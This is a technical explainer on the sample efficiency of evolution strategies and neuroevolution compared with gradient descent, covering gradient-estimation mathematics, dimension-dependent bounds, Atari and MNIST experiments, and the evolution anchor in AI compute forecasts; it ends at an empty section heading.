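# Sample Efficiency of Evolution Strategies and Neuroevolution Compared with Gradient Descent

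## What sample efficiency means for evolution and for gradient descent

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, its weights. It takes an input, such as a photograph, a sentence or the screen of a video game, and computes an output by multiplying and adding with those weights. Training is the search for weights that make the outputs good. Nearly all networks in use today get their weights from gradient descent, which calculates which way to change each weight, changes all of them a little, and repeats. Evolutionary algorithms make variants of a network, test them, and build the next variants from the ones that scored well, without calculating which way to change each weight.

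A method is more sample-efficient the fewer data items, environment steps or trials it needs to reach a given performance. Evolutionary methods have a reputation for needing many more than gradient descent. The size of the gap matters for choosing a training method and for some forecasts of how much computation AI will need. Natural selection is also a search by variation and scoring, so if such searches are wasteful, the computation that animal brains performed over evolutionary history may be a poor guide to how much an AI system needs.

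### Losses, gradients and rewards

A loss is a single number that measures how wrong a network's outputs are. A network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs has a high loss when it gives the wrong label a high probability. Each training step usually adjusts the network to lower its average loss on a batch of a few dozen to a few thousand examples.

The gradient of the loss has one entry for each weight, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases and the others stay fixed. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights, then computes a new gradient on a new batch.

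Backpropagation computes the gradient for every weight in one backward sweep, by applying the chain rule of calculus from the loss back through the network and reusing the intermediate results. Without it, one could change each weight separately and rerun the network to see how the loss changes, but a network with a million weights would need a million extra runs for a single step. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, estimated that leaving out backpropagation saves about two thirds of the computation, so a run with a backward sweep takes roughly as much computation as three plain runs. That sweep produces a million numbers, whereas testing a variant takes one run and produces only its score. This difference is the main reason to expect evolution to need more computation.

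Backpropagation needs an unbroken chain of known, differentiable operations between the weights and the loss, and reinforcement learning usually lacks one. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and collects rewards, without being given the correct actions to copy. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, here a neural network. One exchange of observation and action is an environment step, and a complete run of steps, such as one game, is an episode. The reward depends on the weights through the simulator or game, and the learning method has no access to its inner workings, so no exact gradient of the reward is available.

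Gradient-based methods get around this in two main ways. A policy gradient method has the agent choose its actions with some randomness, then makes the actions that preceded high rewards more probable. Backpropagation still computes how to make an action more probable, but the only evidence that the action was good comes from trying it, and that evidence is noisy. Q-learning trains a network to predict the future reward that would follow each available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted reward. Both methods lose part of their advantage over evolution because they also have to learn from trial and error.

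### Three families of evolutionary search

Evolutionary algorithms use terms from biology. A population of candidates goes through generations, mutation changes the candidates at random, and fitness is a candidate's score. A fitness evaluation is one trial of one candidate that returns a single score.

The oldest form of evolution strategy (ES), which Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel developed from the 1960s on, has one parent and one mutated offspring, and the offspring replaces the parent if it does at least as well. OpenAI-ES, the version that Salimans and colleagues built at OpenAI, makes many copies of one set of weights, adds random noise to every weight of every copy, and scores them all. It then moves the original weights along the average of the noise vectors, each weighted by its copy's score, so a weight increases if the copies in which it rose tended to score better. OpenAI-ES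 evaluates its copies in mirrored pairs, with the same noise but opposite signs, so each random direction takes two evaluations. The number of copies it needs tends to grow with the task's intrinsic dimension, which is the number of directions in weight space that matter for the task.

A genetic algorithm (GA) does no averaging. In *Deep Neuroevolution*, Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017) used a very simple GA to train game-playing networks with over four million weights. Each generation had about 1,000 networks. The algorithm kept the best few as parents and made each child by adding noise to the weights of a randomly chosen parent. It also carried the best network over unchanged. It did not use crossover, the mixing of two parents' weights that many genetic algorithms include.

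Neuroevolution is any use of evolutionary algorithms on neural networks. It includes the two families above when they tune weights, and it also includes evolving a network's structure, meaning how many neurons it has and which connects to which. NEAT, a method that Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen published in 2002, evolves structure and weights together. It temporarily protects new structures so that they do not die out before their weights have had time to improve. Plain gradient descent cannot add neurons, which is why evolution has been a natural way to search for structure. In some methods, evolution proposes a structure and backpropagation then trains its weights, so a single fitness evaluation can contain an entire training run. Researchers call the training of each network the inner loop and the search over networks the outer loop.

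Such and colleagues class OpenAI-ES as a gradient-based method, despite its name, because its weighted average approximates the gradient. They treat only the genetic algorithm (GA) as gradient-free. A measured gap in sample efficiency between OpenAI-ES and backpropagation is therefore a gap between an estimated gradient and an exact one. It need not carry over to a search that keeps the best performers without estimating a gradient, which at first sight is closer to natural selection.

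### What to count

The comparisons that follow use an efficiency ratio, R, which is the amount of a resource that an evolutionary method uses divided by the amount that a gradient method uses to reach the same performance. R = 10 means that evolution uses ten times as much, and R below 1 means that it uses less. R is meaningful only when the resource is specified. The resource can be data items or environment steps, which matter when data is scarce or when a real robot must take the steps. It can also be fitness evaluations, floating-point operations (FLOP), or elapsed time.

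R can be very different when measured in images and in FLOP. Suppose a gradient method improves an image classifier by one step, using a batch of 100 images. An evolution strategy makes 1,000 variants, scores them all on the same 100 images, and finds an equally good step. (Whether 1,000 variants would be enough depends on the network; this example assumes so to make the two methods comparable.) The evolution strategy used no new data, so R in images is 1. But it ran the network over the batch 1,000 times, while the gradient method did the equivalent of about three runs, so R in FLOP is about 330.

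In the next example, the network plays a game. A policy gradient method plays 100 episodes to make one step, and the evolution strategy again tries 1,000 variants. This time it cannot reuse anything and needs 1,000 new episodes, because each variant acts differently and changes how the game unfolds. R is 10 in episodes but only about 3.3 in FLOP, because backpropagation adds computation to each of the gradient method's 100 episodes. Elapsed time depends on the machines. The last row of the table assumes 1,000 computers for the evolution strategy and one for the gradient method, and ignores communication time.

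| What one counts | R, image classifier | R, game player |
|---|---|---|
| Images or episodes | 1 | 10 |
| FLOP | about 330 | about 3.3 |
| Elapsed time, 1,000 computers against one | about 1/3 | about 1/300 |

The table has no separate row for fitness evaluations because the classifier's gradient method makes none, and in the game one evaluation is one episode. The order of the rows reverses between the two tasks. On images, the evolution strategy appears to need no extra data but far more arithmetic than gradient descent, while in the game its disadvantage is mostly in data.

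Real experiments show the same kind of spread. Salimans and colleagues trained OpenAI-ES on 51 Atari games for a billion frames each and compared its final scores with published results for A3C, a policy gradient method trained for 320 million frames. ES did better on 23 games and worse on 28, which is close enough to equal for a rough ratio. R was about 3 in frames. It was about 1 in computation, since ES does no backpropagation and has no value function (a learned predictor of future reward) to train. It was about 1/24 in elapsed time, since ES took an hour per game on 720 processors and A3C took a day. Such and colleagues report a wider spread for their GA. It used a billion frames, compared with 200 million for DQN, a Q-learning method, so R in frames was 5. But the GA finished in about four hours, while DQN took seven to ten days.

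Elapsed time is the least informative of these measures about the method itself. Salimans and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to walk in about 11 hours on one 18-core machine, and in 10 minutes on 1,440 cores. The total work was similar, at about 200 and 240 core-hours. Evolution strategies spread well over many machines because each worker needs to report only a score, and the other workers can regenerate the noise behind it from a shared random seed. That is an advantage, but it has little to do with how much search the problem takes.

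The number of environment steps per fitness evaluation varies, because a network that survives longer in a game uses more frames per trial. With a budget of a billion frames, the GA runs of Such and colleagues lasted from 348 to 1,834 generations. At 1,000 networks a generation, that is roughly 350,000 to 1.8 million evaluations for the same number of frames. Because a mediocre player can have one good game, in every generation the GA also replayed its ten best networks for 30 more episodes each before choosing a winner, and Such and colleagues counted those frames as part of training.

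"Equal performance" also needs a stated level. On a simulated two-legged walker, Salimans and colleagues compared how many environment steps ES and TRPO, a policy gradient method, needed. ES needed 0.41 times as many steps as TRPO to get a quarter of the way to TRPO's final performance, but 7.88 times as many to get all the way. R can therefore be above or below 1 for the same two algorithms on the same task, depending on the performance level chosen.

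### One life as one sample, and the evolution anchor

For natural selection, a sample is one organism's life. An animal may take in an enormous amount of information during its life, and its brain may learn from much of it, but selection acts mostly on how many offspring it leaves. Gwern's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes reproductive fitness as a slow, sample-inefficient outer signal that trains faster learners inside it. The signal is also sparse, and one data point about a genome can take years to arrive.

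The best-known attempt to quantify this search is the evolution anchor, from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report that Ajeya Cotra circulated in 2020. The report estimates when developers could afford the computation to train a transformative AI, meaning one with an effect on the world at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's. Cotra weighted several reference points from biology to get a distribution of the computation required, then compared it with the computation that a project might be able to buy in each future year. According to a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, the evolution anchor gets a weight of 10%, and the lifetime anchor, which counts only the computation in one human brain up to the age of 32, gets 5%.

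Sempere's *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* reproduces Cotra's calculation, which multiplies the time since the first neurons by the amount of neural computation going on at any moment.

- Time: animals with neurons go back about 600 million years, which Cotra rounds to 10¹⁶ seconds. (Elsewhere in the same passage she writes "1 billion years"; at this precision the difference hardly matters.)
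- Computation per animal: about 10⁴ FLOP per second, her figure for a nematode, a tiny worm.
- Number of animals alive at once: about 10²¹, the middle of a range of 10²⁰ to 10²² for nematodes today.

The product is 10⁴¹ FLOP. A worm is a reasonable choice for the average ancestor because small nervous systems dominate the total. Seven billion humans at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each come to 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second, slightly less than the 10²⁵ of all the nematodes. For most of evolutionary history there were few or no humans, while Cotra thinks it likely that tiny animals were about as numerous as they are now. Epoch AI notes that PaLM, a large language model that Google trained in 2022, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, some 17 orders of magnitude less than the estimate for evolution.

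Getting from a fact about worms to a forecast about machines requires an assumption about efficiency. Cotra writes that one should expect "our architectures and optimization algorithms to be about as efficient as natural selection". Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, read this as "at least as efficient", which makes 10⁴¹ a soft upper bound on the computation training should need. Cotra's wording sets R, the ratio of the computation natural selection uses to what gradient descent needs to reach the same ability, to about 1. If R is larger, the estimate becomes 10⁴¹ divided by R, and a large enough R would make the bound too loose to be useful. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, gave the anchor a weight of only 3% on the ground that evolutionary algorithms are inefficient.

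According to Epoch AI, Cotra expected better algorithms to halve the computation needed every two to three years, and the price of computation to halve about every two and a half. Together those trends would cut the cost of a given result tenfold in about four years, not counting any growth in spending. Each factor of ten in R therefore shifts the forecast by about four years, and an R of 1,000 would make the evolution anchor affordable roughly twelve years earlier, if the trends held that long. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026) credited Cotra's report with foreseeing the current AI boom, but judged that its headline forecast of around the 2050s no longer seems plausible.

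Any R applied to the anchor has to be measured in FLOP, because the anchor is. Most experiments on evolutionary methods report frames or fitness evaluations instead, and the Atari comparison above shows that a threefold gap in frames can be no gap at all in computation. Lives are even harder to convert, because the computation per life depends on how long the average ancestor lived. If it lived for 10⁶ seconds, about twelve days (a guess, for illustration), then 10⁴¹ FLOP amounts to 10³¹ lives at 10¹⁰ FLOP each. If lives were a hundred times longer, the same total would be 10²⁹ lives at 10¹² FLOP each. Before dividing the 10⁴¹ by a ratio measured in evaluations, one has to estimate how much computation an evaluation takes on each side. The 10⁴¹ also covers only neurons. Sempere objects that rerunning evolution would require simulating the animals' surroundings too, which would increase the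 total.

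## How an evolution strategy estimates a gradient, and what each parameter costs

The number of fitness evaluations a search needs depends on how much information each score gives about which way to move the weights. For OpenAI-ES we can calculate this almost exactly, because its weighted average of noise is a known statistical estimate of a gradient. The calculation gives the number of evaluations needed per weight, which makes the total very large for networks with millions of weights. It also shows when a search can get by with fewer.

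### The algorithm

OpenAI-ES keeps one current list of weights, θ, with d entries. Two settings control it besides the number of copies n: the size of the noise, σ, and the learning rate, α. Each generation starts by drawing n noise vectors, ε₁ to εₙ, whose entries are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The copy with weights θ + σεᵢ earns the score Fᵢ, and the score-weighted average of the noise then moves θ:

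θ ← θ + α · (1/(nσ)) · Σ Fᵢεᵢ

The noise has to be large enough to change what the network does, or all the copies score the same and the sum contains no information. Salimans and colleagues found that on some Atari games the perturbed networks tended to choose one fixed action whatever was on the screen. They solved this with virtual batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network using a fixed set of reference inputs, making an untrained network more sensitive to small changes in the image.

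### Why the average follows a gradient

The algorithm climbs the average score of the whole cloud of copies, J(θ) = E[F(θ + σε)], where E is the average over the noise ε. J is a blurred version of F, so it is smooth even if F jumps, as a game score does when one more point ends the level.

To get the gradient of J, write z = θ + σε for the weights of one copy. The copies follow a normal distribution p(z) centred on θ, so J(θ) is the integral of F(z)p(z) over all z. Moving θ shifts the distribution but leaves F(z) alone, which means that the derivative only has to act on p. For a normal distribution, that derivative is p(z) times (z − θ)/σ², which equals p(z) times ε/σ. Putting it back into the integral gives

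∇J(θ) = (1/σ) · E[F(θ + σε) ε]

Dividing the sum in the update rule by nσ gives the sample average of this expression. The average contains no derivative of F, so F can be a simulator, a game or anything else that returns a number.

The same expression is a finite difference in disguise. A finite difference estimates a slope by moving a little and dividing the change in the score by the distance moved. Since ε averages to zero, subtracting the constant F(θ) from every score changes nothing on average:

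∇J(θ) = E[ (F(θ + σε) − F(θ))/σ · ε ]

The fraction is the change in score per unit of movement along ε. When σ is small, it is close to g·ε, the slope of F along ε, where g is the true gradient at θ. Each copy therefore measures the slope along one random direction and contributes a step in that direction proportional to the slope. The contributions average to g because the entries of ε are uncorrelated with variance 1. The classical method moves one weight at a time, and Salimans and colleagues note that ES becomes this method if every worker perturbs a single weight.

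### Mirrored pairs and ranks

Subtracting F(θ) from the scores does not change the estimate on average, but it matters a great deal with a finite number of copies. For example, suppose a network has two weights, both currently 0, and a score of 10 + 3θ₁ − θ₂, whose true gradient is (3, −1). With σ = 0.1 and noise vectors (1, 0.5) and (−0.5, 1), the two copies score 10.25 and 9.75. Multiplying each raw score by its noise vector, summing, and dividing by nσ gives (26.9, 74.4), which is nearly at right angles to the gradient. Almost all of this estimate is the constant 10 multiplied by random noise.

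Now suppose we evaluate each noise vector with both signs and use half the difference between the two scores. The first pair scores 10.25 and 9.75, a slope of 2.5 along (1, 0.5). The second pair scores 9.75 and 10.25, a slope of −2.5 along (−0.5, 1). The average of the two contributions is (1.875, −0.625), which points exactly along (3, −1). The direction is exact only because the two noise vectors are at right angles and of equal length; random draws are a little off. The constant cancels within each mirrored pair, and so does any curvature that is the same on both sides of θ.

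With enough copies, the constant F(θ) would average out even without the subtraction. *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) derives that the estimates with and without the subtraction differ only by random noise, which is proportional to F(θ) and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of copies.

OpenAI-ES also replaces the scores with their ranks, spaced evenly from −0.5 to 0.5. If four copies score 10, 12, 15 and 4,000, the update uses −0.5, −0.17, 0.17 and 0.5. Without ranking, the lucky fourth copy would determine nearly the whole update. Salimans and colleagues report that ranking also makes the search less likely to settle in a poor local optimum early in training. The drawback is that a score of 16 would have counted as much as 4,000, and the update no longer estimates the gradient of the average score. When scoring involves no luck, there is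 less reason to rank, and raw scores are the more natural choice.

### The dimension penalty

If σ is small, the scores have no noise, and the constant has cancelled, the estimate is the average of (g·εᵢ)εᵢ over n independent directions. How closely does this average align with g?

We can rotate the axes so that g lies along the first one without changing the analysis, because normal noise has the same distribution after any rotation. We write |g| for the length of g.

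- Along the first axis, the estimate is |g| times the average of εᵢ₁², which is close to |g|.
- Along each of the other d − 1 axes, it is |g| times the average of εᵢ₁εᵢⱼ. The two factors are independent, so this averages to zero, but with n samples it has a variance of |g|²/n.

The part that points the right way has length |g|. The errors on the other axes are individually tiny, but there are d − 1 of them, and together they have a length of about |g|√(d/n). By Pythagoras the whole estimate has length |g|√(1 + d/n), and the cosine of the angle between it and the true gradient is

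cosine ≈ √(n/(n + d))

A cosine of 1 means the estimate points in the same direction as the gradient, and 0 means the two are at right angles. The table applies the formula to a network with 3,274,634 weights. Its last column, n/(n + d), is the square of the cosine, which is the progress of one step as a share of the progress from the exact gradient. To see why, suppose the score curves downwards equally in every direction, with curvature L. Moving a distance s along a direction at cosine c to the gradient raises the score by c|g|s − Ls²/2. The best s is c|g|/L, which gives a gain of c²|g|²/(2L), or c² times the gain from the exact gradient.

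| Independent directions n | Cosine with the true gradient | Progress per step against the exact gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3.9% | 0.15% |
| 10,000 | 5.5% | 0.30% |
| 136,000 | 20% | 4% |
| 590,000 | 39% | 15% |
| 3,274,634 | 71% | 50% |

Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017), in *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, trained a network of this size to read handwritten digits and found a correlation of 3.9% with 10,000 copies and 20% with about 274,000. These match the formula's values for 5,000 and 136,000 directions, if the copies came in mirrored pairs. The 39% in the table is the correlation they found between the exact gradients of two random batches of images. To match the exact gradient that closely, ES would need about 590,000 directions per step, or 1.2 million evaluations in mirrored pairs.

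The last column also determines the total number of directions tested. With n directions per generation, matching one exact step takes (n + d)/n generations, or n + d directions in total. When n is well below d, a larger population hardly changes this total and mostly saves elapsed time. For example, 5,000 directions over 656 generations is about the same work as 50,000 directions over 66.

An evolution strategy still needs about one direction per weight to match each exact gradient step. With mirrored pairs, this network would need about 6.5 million runs per step, while a run with backpropagation takes about as much compute as three runs without it. The efficiency ratio R, measured in FLOP, would be around two million.

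### Worst-case bounds

The calculation above assumed equal curvature everywhere and covered only one algorithm. For convex problems, optimisation theorists have settled whether a better method that also uses only scores could avoid needing extra evaluations for each added parameter. In these problems the loss is bowl-shaped, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its surface never passes below the surface. The theorists' results use three quantities. L bounds how fast the gradient can change per unit of distance, R₀ is the distance from the starting point to the minimum, and ε (here a number, not noise) is the acceptable error in the loss.

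The upper bound comes from Nesterov and Spokoiny (2015), in *Random Gradient-Free Minimization of Convex Functions*, who proved that methods which step along random directions usually need at most d times more iterations than standard gradient methods. In an earlier discussion paper with the same title, Nesterov (2011) traces the factor to one inequality. An estimate from a single random direction has an average squared length of at most (d + 4)|g|², so the method has to take steps about d times shorter to stay stable. (The rotation argument gives d + 2 for the exact figure.)

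Nesterov also tried the simple version on a standard test quadratic that is hard for gradient methods. At the finest accuracy, ordinary gradient descent took 7,654 steps, while the random method took about 31,000 blocks of d steps, or about 4d times as many steps. He attributes the factor of four to the step size, because his proof only permits steps about 1/(4d) as long as those of gradient descent.

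An upper bound doesn't rule out a better method. *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, 2013) largely ruled one out for a setting closer to machine learning. At each step the algorithm draws one random data item and may evaluate the loss on it at two settings of the weights. The loss is convex, its gradients have a limited average size, and the solution lies within a known region. The number of data items needed grows as d/ε², compared with 1/ε² when gradients are available. The paper proves that no algorithm limited to such pairs of loss values can improve on d/ε² by more than a constant factor, using linear functions as the hard cases.

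| Problem | Using gradients | Using function values only |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth convex loss, exact values | √(LR₀²/ε) steps | d·√(LR₀²/ε) values |
| Convex loss, random data, two values per item | 1/ε² items | d/ε² items |
| Convex loss, random data, one value per item | 1/ε² items | at least d²/ε² items |
| Smooth non-convex loss, until the gradient is smaller than ε | 1/ε² steps | d/ε² steps |

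The entries omit constants, and the smooth convex row is for the fastest known ("accelerated") methods. The third row shows why it helps to compare two weight settings on the same data item. With only one evaluation per item, random differences between items mix with the effect of the weights, and the penalty grows from d to at least d².

Duchi and colleagues also analyzed the case of m directions per data item. The method then needs about 1 + d/m times as many items as the gradient method, a factor equal to one over the square of the cosine from the previous section. With m = d it needs only about twice as many items, but it still uses about 2d function evaluations for each item the gradient method would have used.

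*Lower Bounds For Gradient-Free Convex Optimization And Convex-Concave Saddle-Point Problems* (Dorn, Dvinskikh and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit that holds even without randomness in the data. It lets the algorithm request exact values at any points, choose each point using all earlier answers, and do unlimited computation in between. The algorithm still needs on the order of d√(LR₀²/ε) values, up to a ceiling of d². The ceiling applies because a quadratic function in d variables has (d + 1)(d + 2)/2 coefficients, so that many values are enough to identify it and calculate its minimum. At any accuracy the theorem covers, the algorithm needs at least 5d/16 values, which is just over a million for 3,274,634 weights. The number grows with d because each score is a single number, while the information about which way to move is spread over d numbers. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026),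 a survey of Nesterov's work, also describes this dependence on dimension.

These bounds apply to methods that must succeed on every problem in a class, including the hardest. The lower bounds also assume a convex loss, which neural networks do not have. For nonconvex losses, Nesterov gives only an upper bound, the d/ε² in the last row of the table, and it guarantees a point where the gradient is nearly zero, which may not be a good solution. A rough loss can require more steps. *Oracle Complexity in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2021) proves that gradient descent on a randomly blurred function can need a number of steps that grows strongly with d, even when the original function is simple and convex. The blurring itself causes this, so it would also slow a method that had the exact gradient of the blurred function.

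### When extra weights cost nothing

Zhang and colleagues found that a network trained with poor gradient estimates, from 5,000 directions per generation, read digits nearly as well as one trained by backpropagation. The worst case, in which an evolution strategy needs one direction per weight to match an exact gradient step, evidently does not describe this problem. If it did, matching one exact step would take 656 generations, and training would be hopelessly slow.

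Salimans and colleagues explain why with a linear model that predicts a number y from features x, using ŷ = x·w. Listing every feature twice doubles the number of weights, giving ŷ = x·w₁ + x·w₂. The problem is no harder, because the prediction depends only on the sum w₁ + w₂. Under ES, this sum follows exactly the path that w would have taken, provided that two settings are adjusted. The sum of two independent noise vectors has √2 times the standard deviation of one, so the standard deviation of the noise in each copy of the weights must be divided by √2 (Salimans and colleagues write that it should be halved, but it is the variance that halves). Both copies also move at each update, so the learning rate must be halved.

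Doubling the number of weights did not change the problem's intrinsic dimension, the number of directions that affect the score. But the cosine fell from √(n/(n + d)) to √(n/(n + 2d)), because half of the noise now goes into changes where w₁ rises and w₂ falls by the same amount, which have no effect on the prediction. A low cosine is therefore weak evidence of slow learning, since errors in directions that don't affect the score also lower it.

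One can make this more precise by repeating the progress calculation with unequal curvatures. An error in some direction lowers the score in proportion to the curvature there, and in a flat direction it costs nothing. Let k be the sum of the curvatures in all directions, divided by the largest one. Then k takes the place of d, and n random directions achieve about n/(n + k) of the progress that the exact gradient can guarantee. If every direction is equally curved, k is d and the full penalty applies. Suppose instead that our network had 1,000 directions with curvature 1 and that the other 3.27 million had curvature 0.0001. Then k would be about 1,330, and a population of a few thousand would be ample. (These curvatures are invented. How curved the losses of real networks are has to come from measurement.)

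Beyond the example, Salimans and colleagues offer only indirect evidence. They ran ES on Atari with a smaller and a larger network, and the larger one did slightly better on average, which is hard to reconcile with ES needing data in proportion to the number of weights. They suspect that large networks have fewer poor local optima, which also helps ordinary gradient training. If so, a larger network could be easier to evolve even if the extra weights made ES somewhat less sample-efficient, and the comparison does not separate the two effects.

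Dorn and colleagues' bounds formalize the idea that few directions matter. The bounds shrink when the solution is close to a known point, with distance measured as the sum of the absolute changes in all weights. This distance is small when a few weights account for most of the change. The factor for smooth convex problems then drops from d to √d, which is about 1,800 for the digit-reading network, and the factor for non-smooth ones drops to a logarithm of d. Researchers can also reduce the number of directions by restricting the noise to a small set of them, as they do with low-rank perturbations of language models.

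The penalty matters less, too, in a comparison with a policy gradient, which is itself a noisy estimate.

### Changing the shape of the cloud

OpenAI-ES adds noise of the same size, σ, to every weight. If the score is a thousand times more sensitive to some weights than to others, any single σ will be too large for the first group or too small for the second. Two older families of evolution strategy adapt the noise distribution.

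The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES), which Nikolaus Hansen and Andreas Ostermeier published in 2001, draws its candidates from a normal distribution with a full covariance matrix. The matrix sets how far the noise spreads along each weight and which weights tend to change together. After each generation, the algorithm moves the centre of the distribution towards the better candidates and stretches it along the directions in which they lay. On a long, narrow ridge, the distribution becomes long and narrow too, and the search proceeds as if it were on a round hill.

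Salimans and colleagues credit CMA-ES with great success in low to medium dimensions. Its covariance matrix limits it in higher dimensions, because the matrix has d(d + 1)/2 independent entries. That is about 500,000 for a thousand weights and 5.4 trillion for the digit-reading network, or about 21 terabytes at four bytes each. A matrix of curvatures also has as many unknowns as the quadratic functions of Dorn and colleagues, so learning all of it from scores takes on the order of d² evaluations unless it has some simple structure. CMA-ES therefore helps with badly scaled problems but does little about the number of weights.

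Natural evolution strategies (NES), which Daan Wierstra and colleagues introduced in 2008, follow the gradient of the average score J with respect to both the centre and the spread of the cloud. They use the natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the distribution of candidates. The plain gradient treats a shift of 0.1 in the centre as equally large regardless of the cloud's spread, although the shift hardly changes a cloud with σ = 10 and produces an entirely different set of candidates when σ = 0.01.

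Zhang and colleagues describe OpenAI-ES as a simplified NES that moves only the centre of the search distribution. With σ fixed and equal for all weights, the natural gradient of the centre is σ² times the plain one, so changing the learning rate makes up for the difference. OpenAI-ES also gives up adapting the spread, σ. Salimans and colleagues tried adapting it during training, saw no benefit and kept it fixed.

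### A neighbourhood of weights rather than a point

The discussion of cosines so far has treated ES as a noisy way to estimate the gradient of F at θ. That is accurate only when σ is small. In general, ES climbs J, the average score of the cloud, and J can peak in a different place from F. *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) tested how much this matters, first on artificial landscapes with two weights and then on a simulated humanoid.

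In one landscape, shaped like a doughnut, the score rises towards the centre but drops to zero in a small area around the peak. With σ = 0.16, ES centred its cloud in the middle of this hole, because most of the copies then landed on the high ring around it. With σ = 0.002, it stopped at the edge of the hole, as ordinary finite differences did. On a ridge that narrows as it rises, finite differences reached the end, but ES with σ = 0.12 stopped part of the way up, because further along too many copies would have fallen off the sides.

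The wide cloud does better on other landscapes. On a slope broken up by small local peaks, ES with σ = 0.16 passed over all of them and reached the best area, while finite differences got stuck at the first. ES with σ = 0.18 also crossed a flat gap of zero score that stopped finite differences. Lehman and colleagues tested whether finite differences could cross the gap with momentum, which gradient methods often use to keep a search moving in its current direction. With enough momentum they could, but they also ran off a cliff in a control landscape that had no score to gain beyond it. ES stopped at the cliff because none of its copies had found any score on the other side.

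Lehman and colleagues trained humanoid controllers of about 167,000 weights with ES, with the GA from *Deep Neuroevolution* and with TRPO, until each walked with a score of about 6,000. They then added random noise to the finished weights and measured the median perturbed network's score as a fraction of the original's. Across ten trained networks per method, with noise of the size ES had used in training (σ = 0.02), ES networks kept significantly more of their performance than networks from either other method. TRPO uses no weight noise in training, so one would expect its networks to be more fragile. The GA is a better control because it does use weight noise, though of a smaller size (σ = 0.00224), and its networks were the least robust of the three even to noise of that size. The GA could not train with larger mutations because they too rarely preserved the parent's abilities.

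This complicates any efficiency ratio that includes ES. "Equal performance" refers to the score of the network at the centre of the cloud, but ES also used some of its evaluations to make the neighbouring networks good. Whether that is useful depends on the application. Lehman and colleagues suggest that robust networks may tolerate other kinds of noise or need less numerical precision, but they did not test either idea. In their experiments, ES used a million episodes to reach a score of 6,000, and the GA used 62.5 million, about 60 times as many. TRPO used 21.5 million environment steps. ES would have matched that only if its episodes had averaged fewer than 22 steps, and Lehman and colleagues judged TRPO the more sample-efficient method here.

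*Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* argues, contrary to the title of Lehman and colleagues' paper, that the ES and finite-difference estimates become the same as the population grows. The two positions are compatible because they use "finite differences" in different senses. The convergence proof compares ES with finite differences that use perturbations of the same size, while Lehman and colleagues reserve the term for tiny perturbations, which measure the slope at one point. More copies reduce the random error in the estimate of ∇J but do not bring J closer to F. Only a smaller σ does that, and Lehman and colleagues recommend it to anyone who wants ES to imitate gradient descent. Noisy scores limit how small σ can be, because randomness in the episode hides the effect of a very small perturbation. The humanoid therefore needed σ = 0.02, while the digit-reading network,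 whose scores had no such randomness, could use 0.002 and behave almost exactly like gradient descent with added noise.

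## Supervised learning, where the exact gradient is available

In supervised learning, every training example comes with its correct answer, so backpropagation can compute the exact gradient of the loss. Evolution should do worst in this setting. The gap can also be measured most cleanly here, by comparing an evolution strategy's update direction with that of the exact gradient at every step.

In supervised learning, evolution first looked competitive with gradient descent on tiny networks. Morse and Stanley (2016), in *Simple Evolutionary Optimization Can Rival Stochastic Gradient Descent In Neural Networks*, tested an evolutionary algorithm that scores each network on a small batch of examples, sometimes only two, instead of the whole training set. These scores are very noisy, so the algorithm combines each network's score with those of its ancestors. On networks of roughly a thousand weights,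 it did about as well as gradient descent, and Morse and Stanley suggested that evolution might become the first workable alternative for deep learning. The result is weak support for that suggestion, because if evolution needs more evaluations as the number of weights grows, the disadvantage would be hardest to detect in small networks.

### Ten thousand copies against one gradient

Zhang and colleagues made the comparison in 2017 on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, using the network of 3,274,634 weights from the previous section. MNIST was already an easy benchmark by then, and they chose it because a network's score on labelled images doesn't depend on chance, unlike its score in a game.

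At each step, both methods received the same batch of 50 images. Gradient descent computed the exact gradient for the batch, while OpenAI-ES scored 10,000 perturbed copies of the network on it. The ES estimate's correlation with the exact gradient averaged 3.9% over 2,000 steps and barely changed. Gradient descent also follows a noisy direction, since the exact gradients of two random batches have a correlation of only 39.04%. If the errors in the two batch gradients are independent, each has a correlation of about 62% (the square root of 39%) with the gradient over all the images.

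After 2,000 steps, ES classified 96.99% of the test digits correctly, averaged over five runs, and gradient descent classified 98.69% correctly, so ES made 2.3 times as many errors.

Both methods went through the same 100,000 images, so R is 1 when measured in images. ES ran the network 10,000 times on each batch, while a gradient step takes about as much computation as three runs, so R is about 3,300 when measured in computation. Over the whole training, that is a billion image evaluations against the equivalent of 300,000. This understates the gap, because R should compare the two methods at equal performance, and gradient descent presumably passed 96.99% well before its last step. Still, 3,300 is several hundred times smaller than the two million needed to match every exact gradient step, because training tolerated very poor update directions.

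The 3.9% matches the cosine formula if the copies came in mirrored pairs, but Zhang and colleagues do not mention pairs and describe each copy's noise as an independent draw. With the constant part of the score removed, independent copies would have given 5.5% here, and 28% instead of the measured 20% at about 274,000 copies. Mirrored and independent copies take the same amount of computation, because each copy needs its own run.

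Besides the time needed to score the copies, one machine took about 90 seconds per step to add up the 10,000 noise vectors, each with over three million entries. Zhang and colleagues cut this to 1.4 seconds by having each copy perturb only one randomly chosen group of up to 5,000 weights, but then they needed 50,000 copies to reach the same accuracy. With 500 worker machines instead of 100, the new version finished in about half the time, though it used five times as many fitness evaluations.

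### Predicting what a larger population would do

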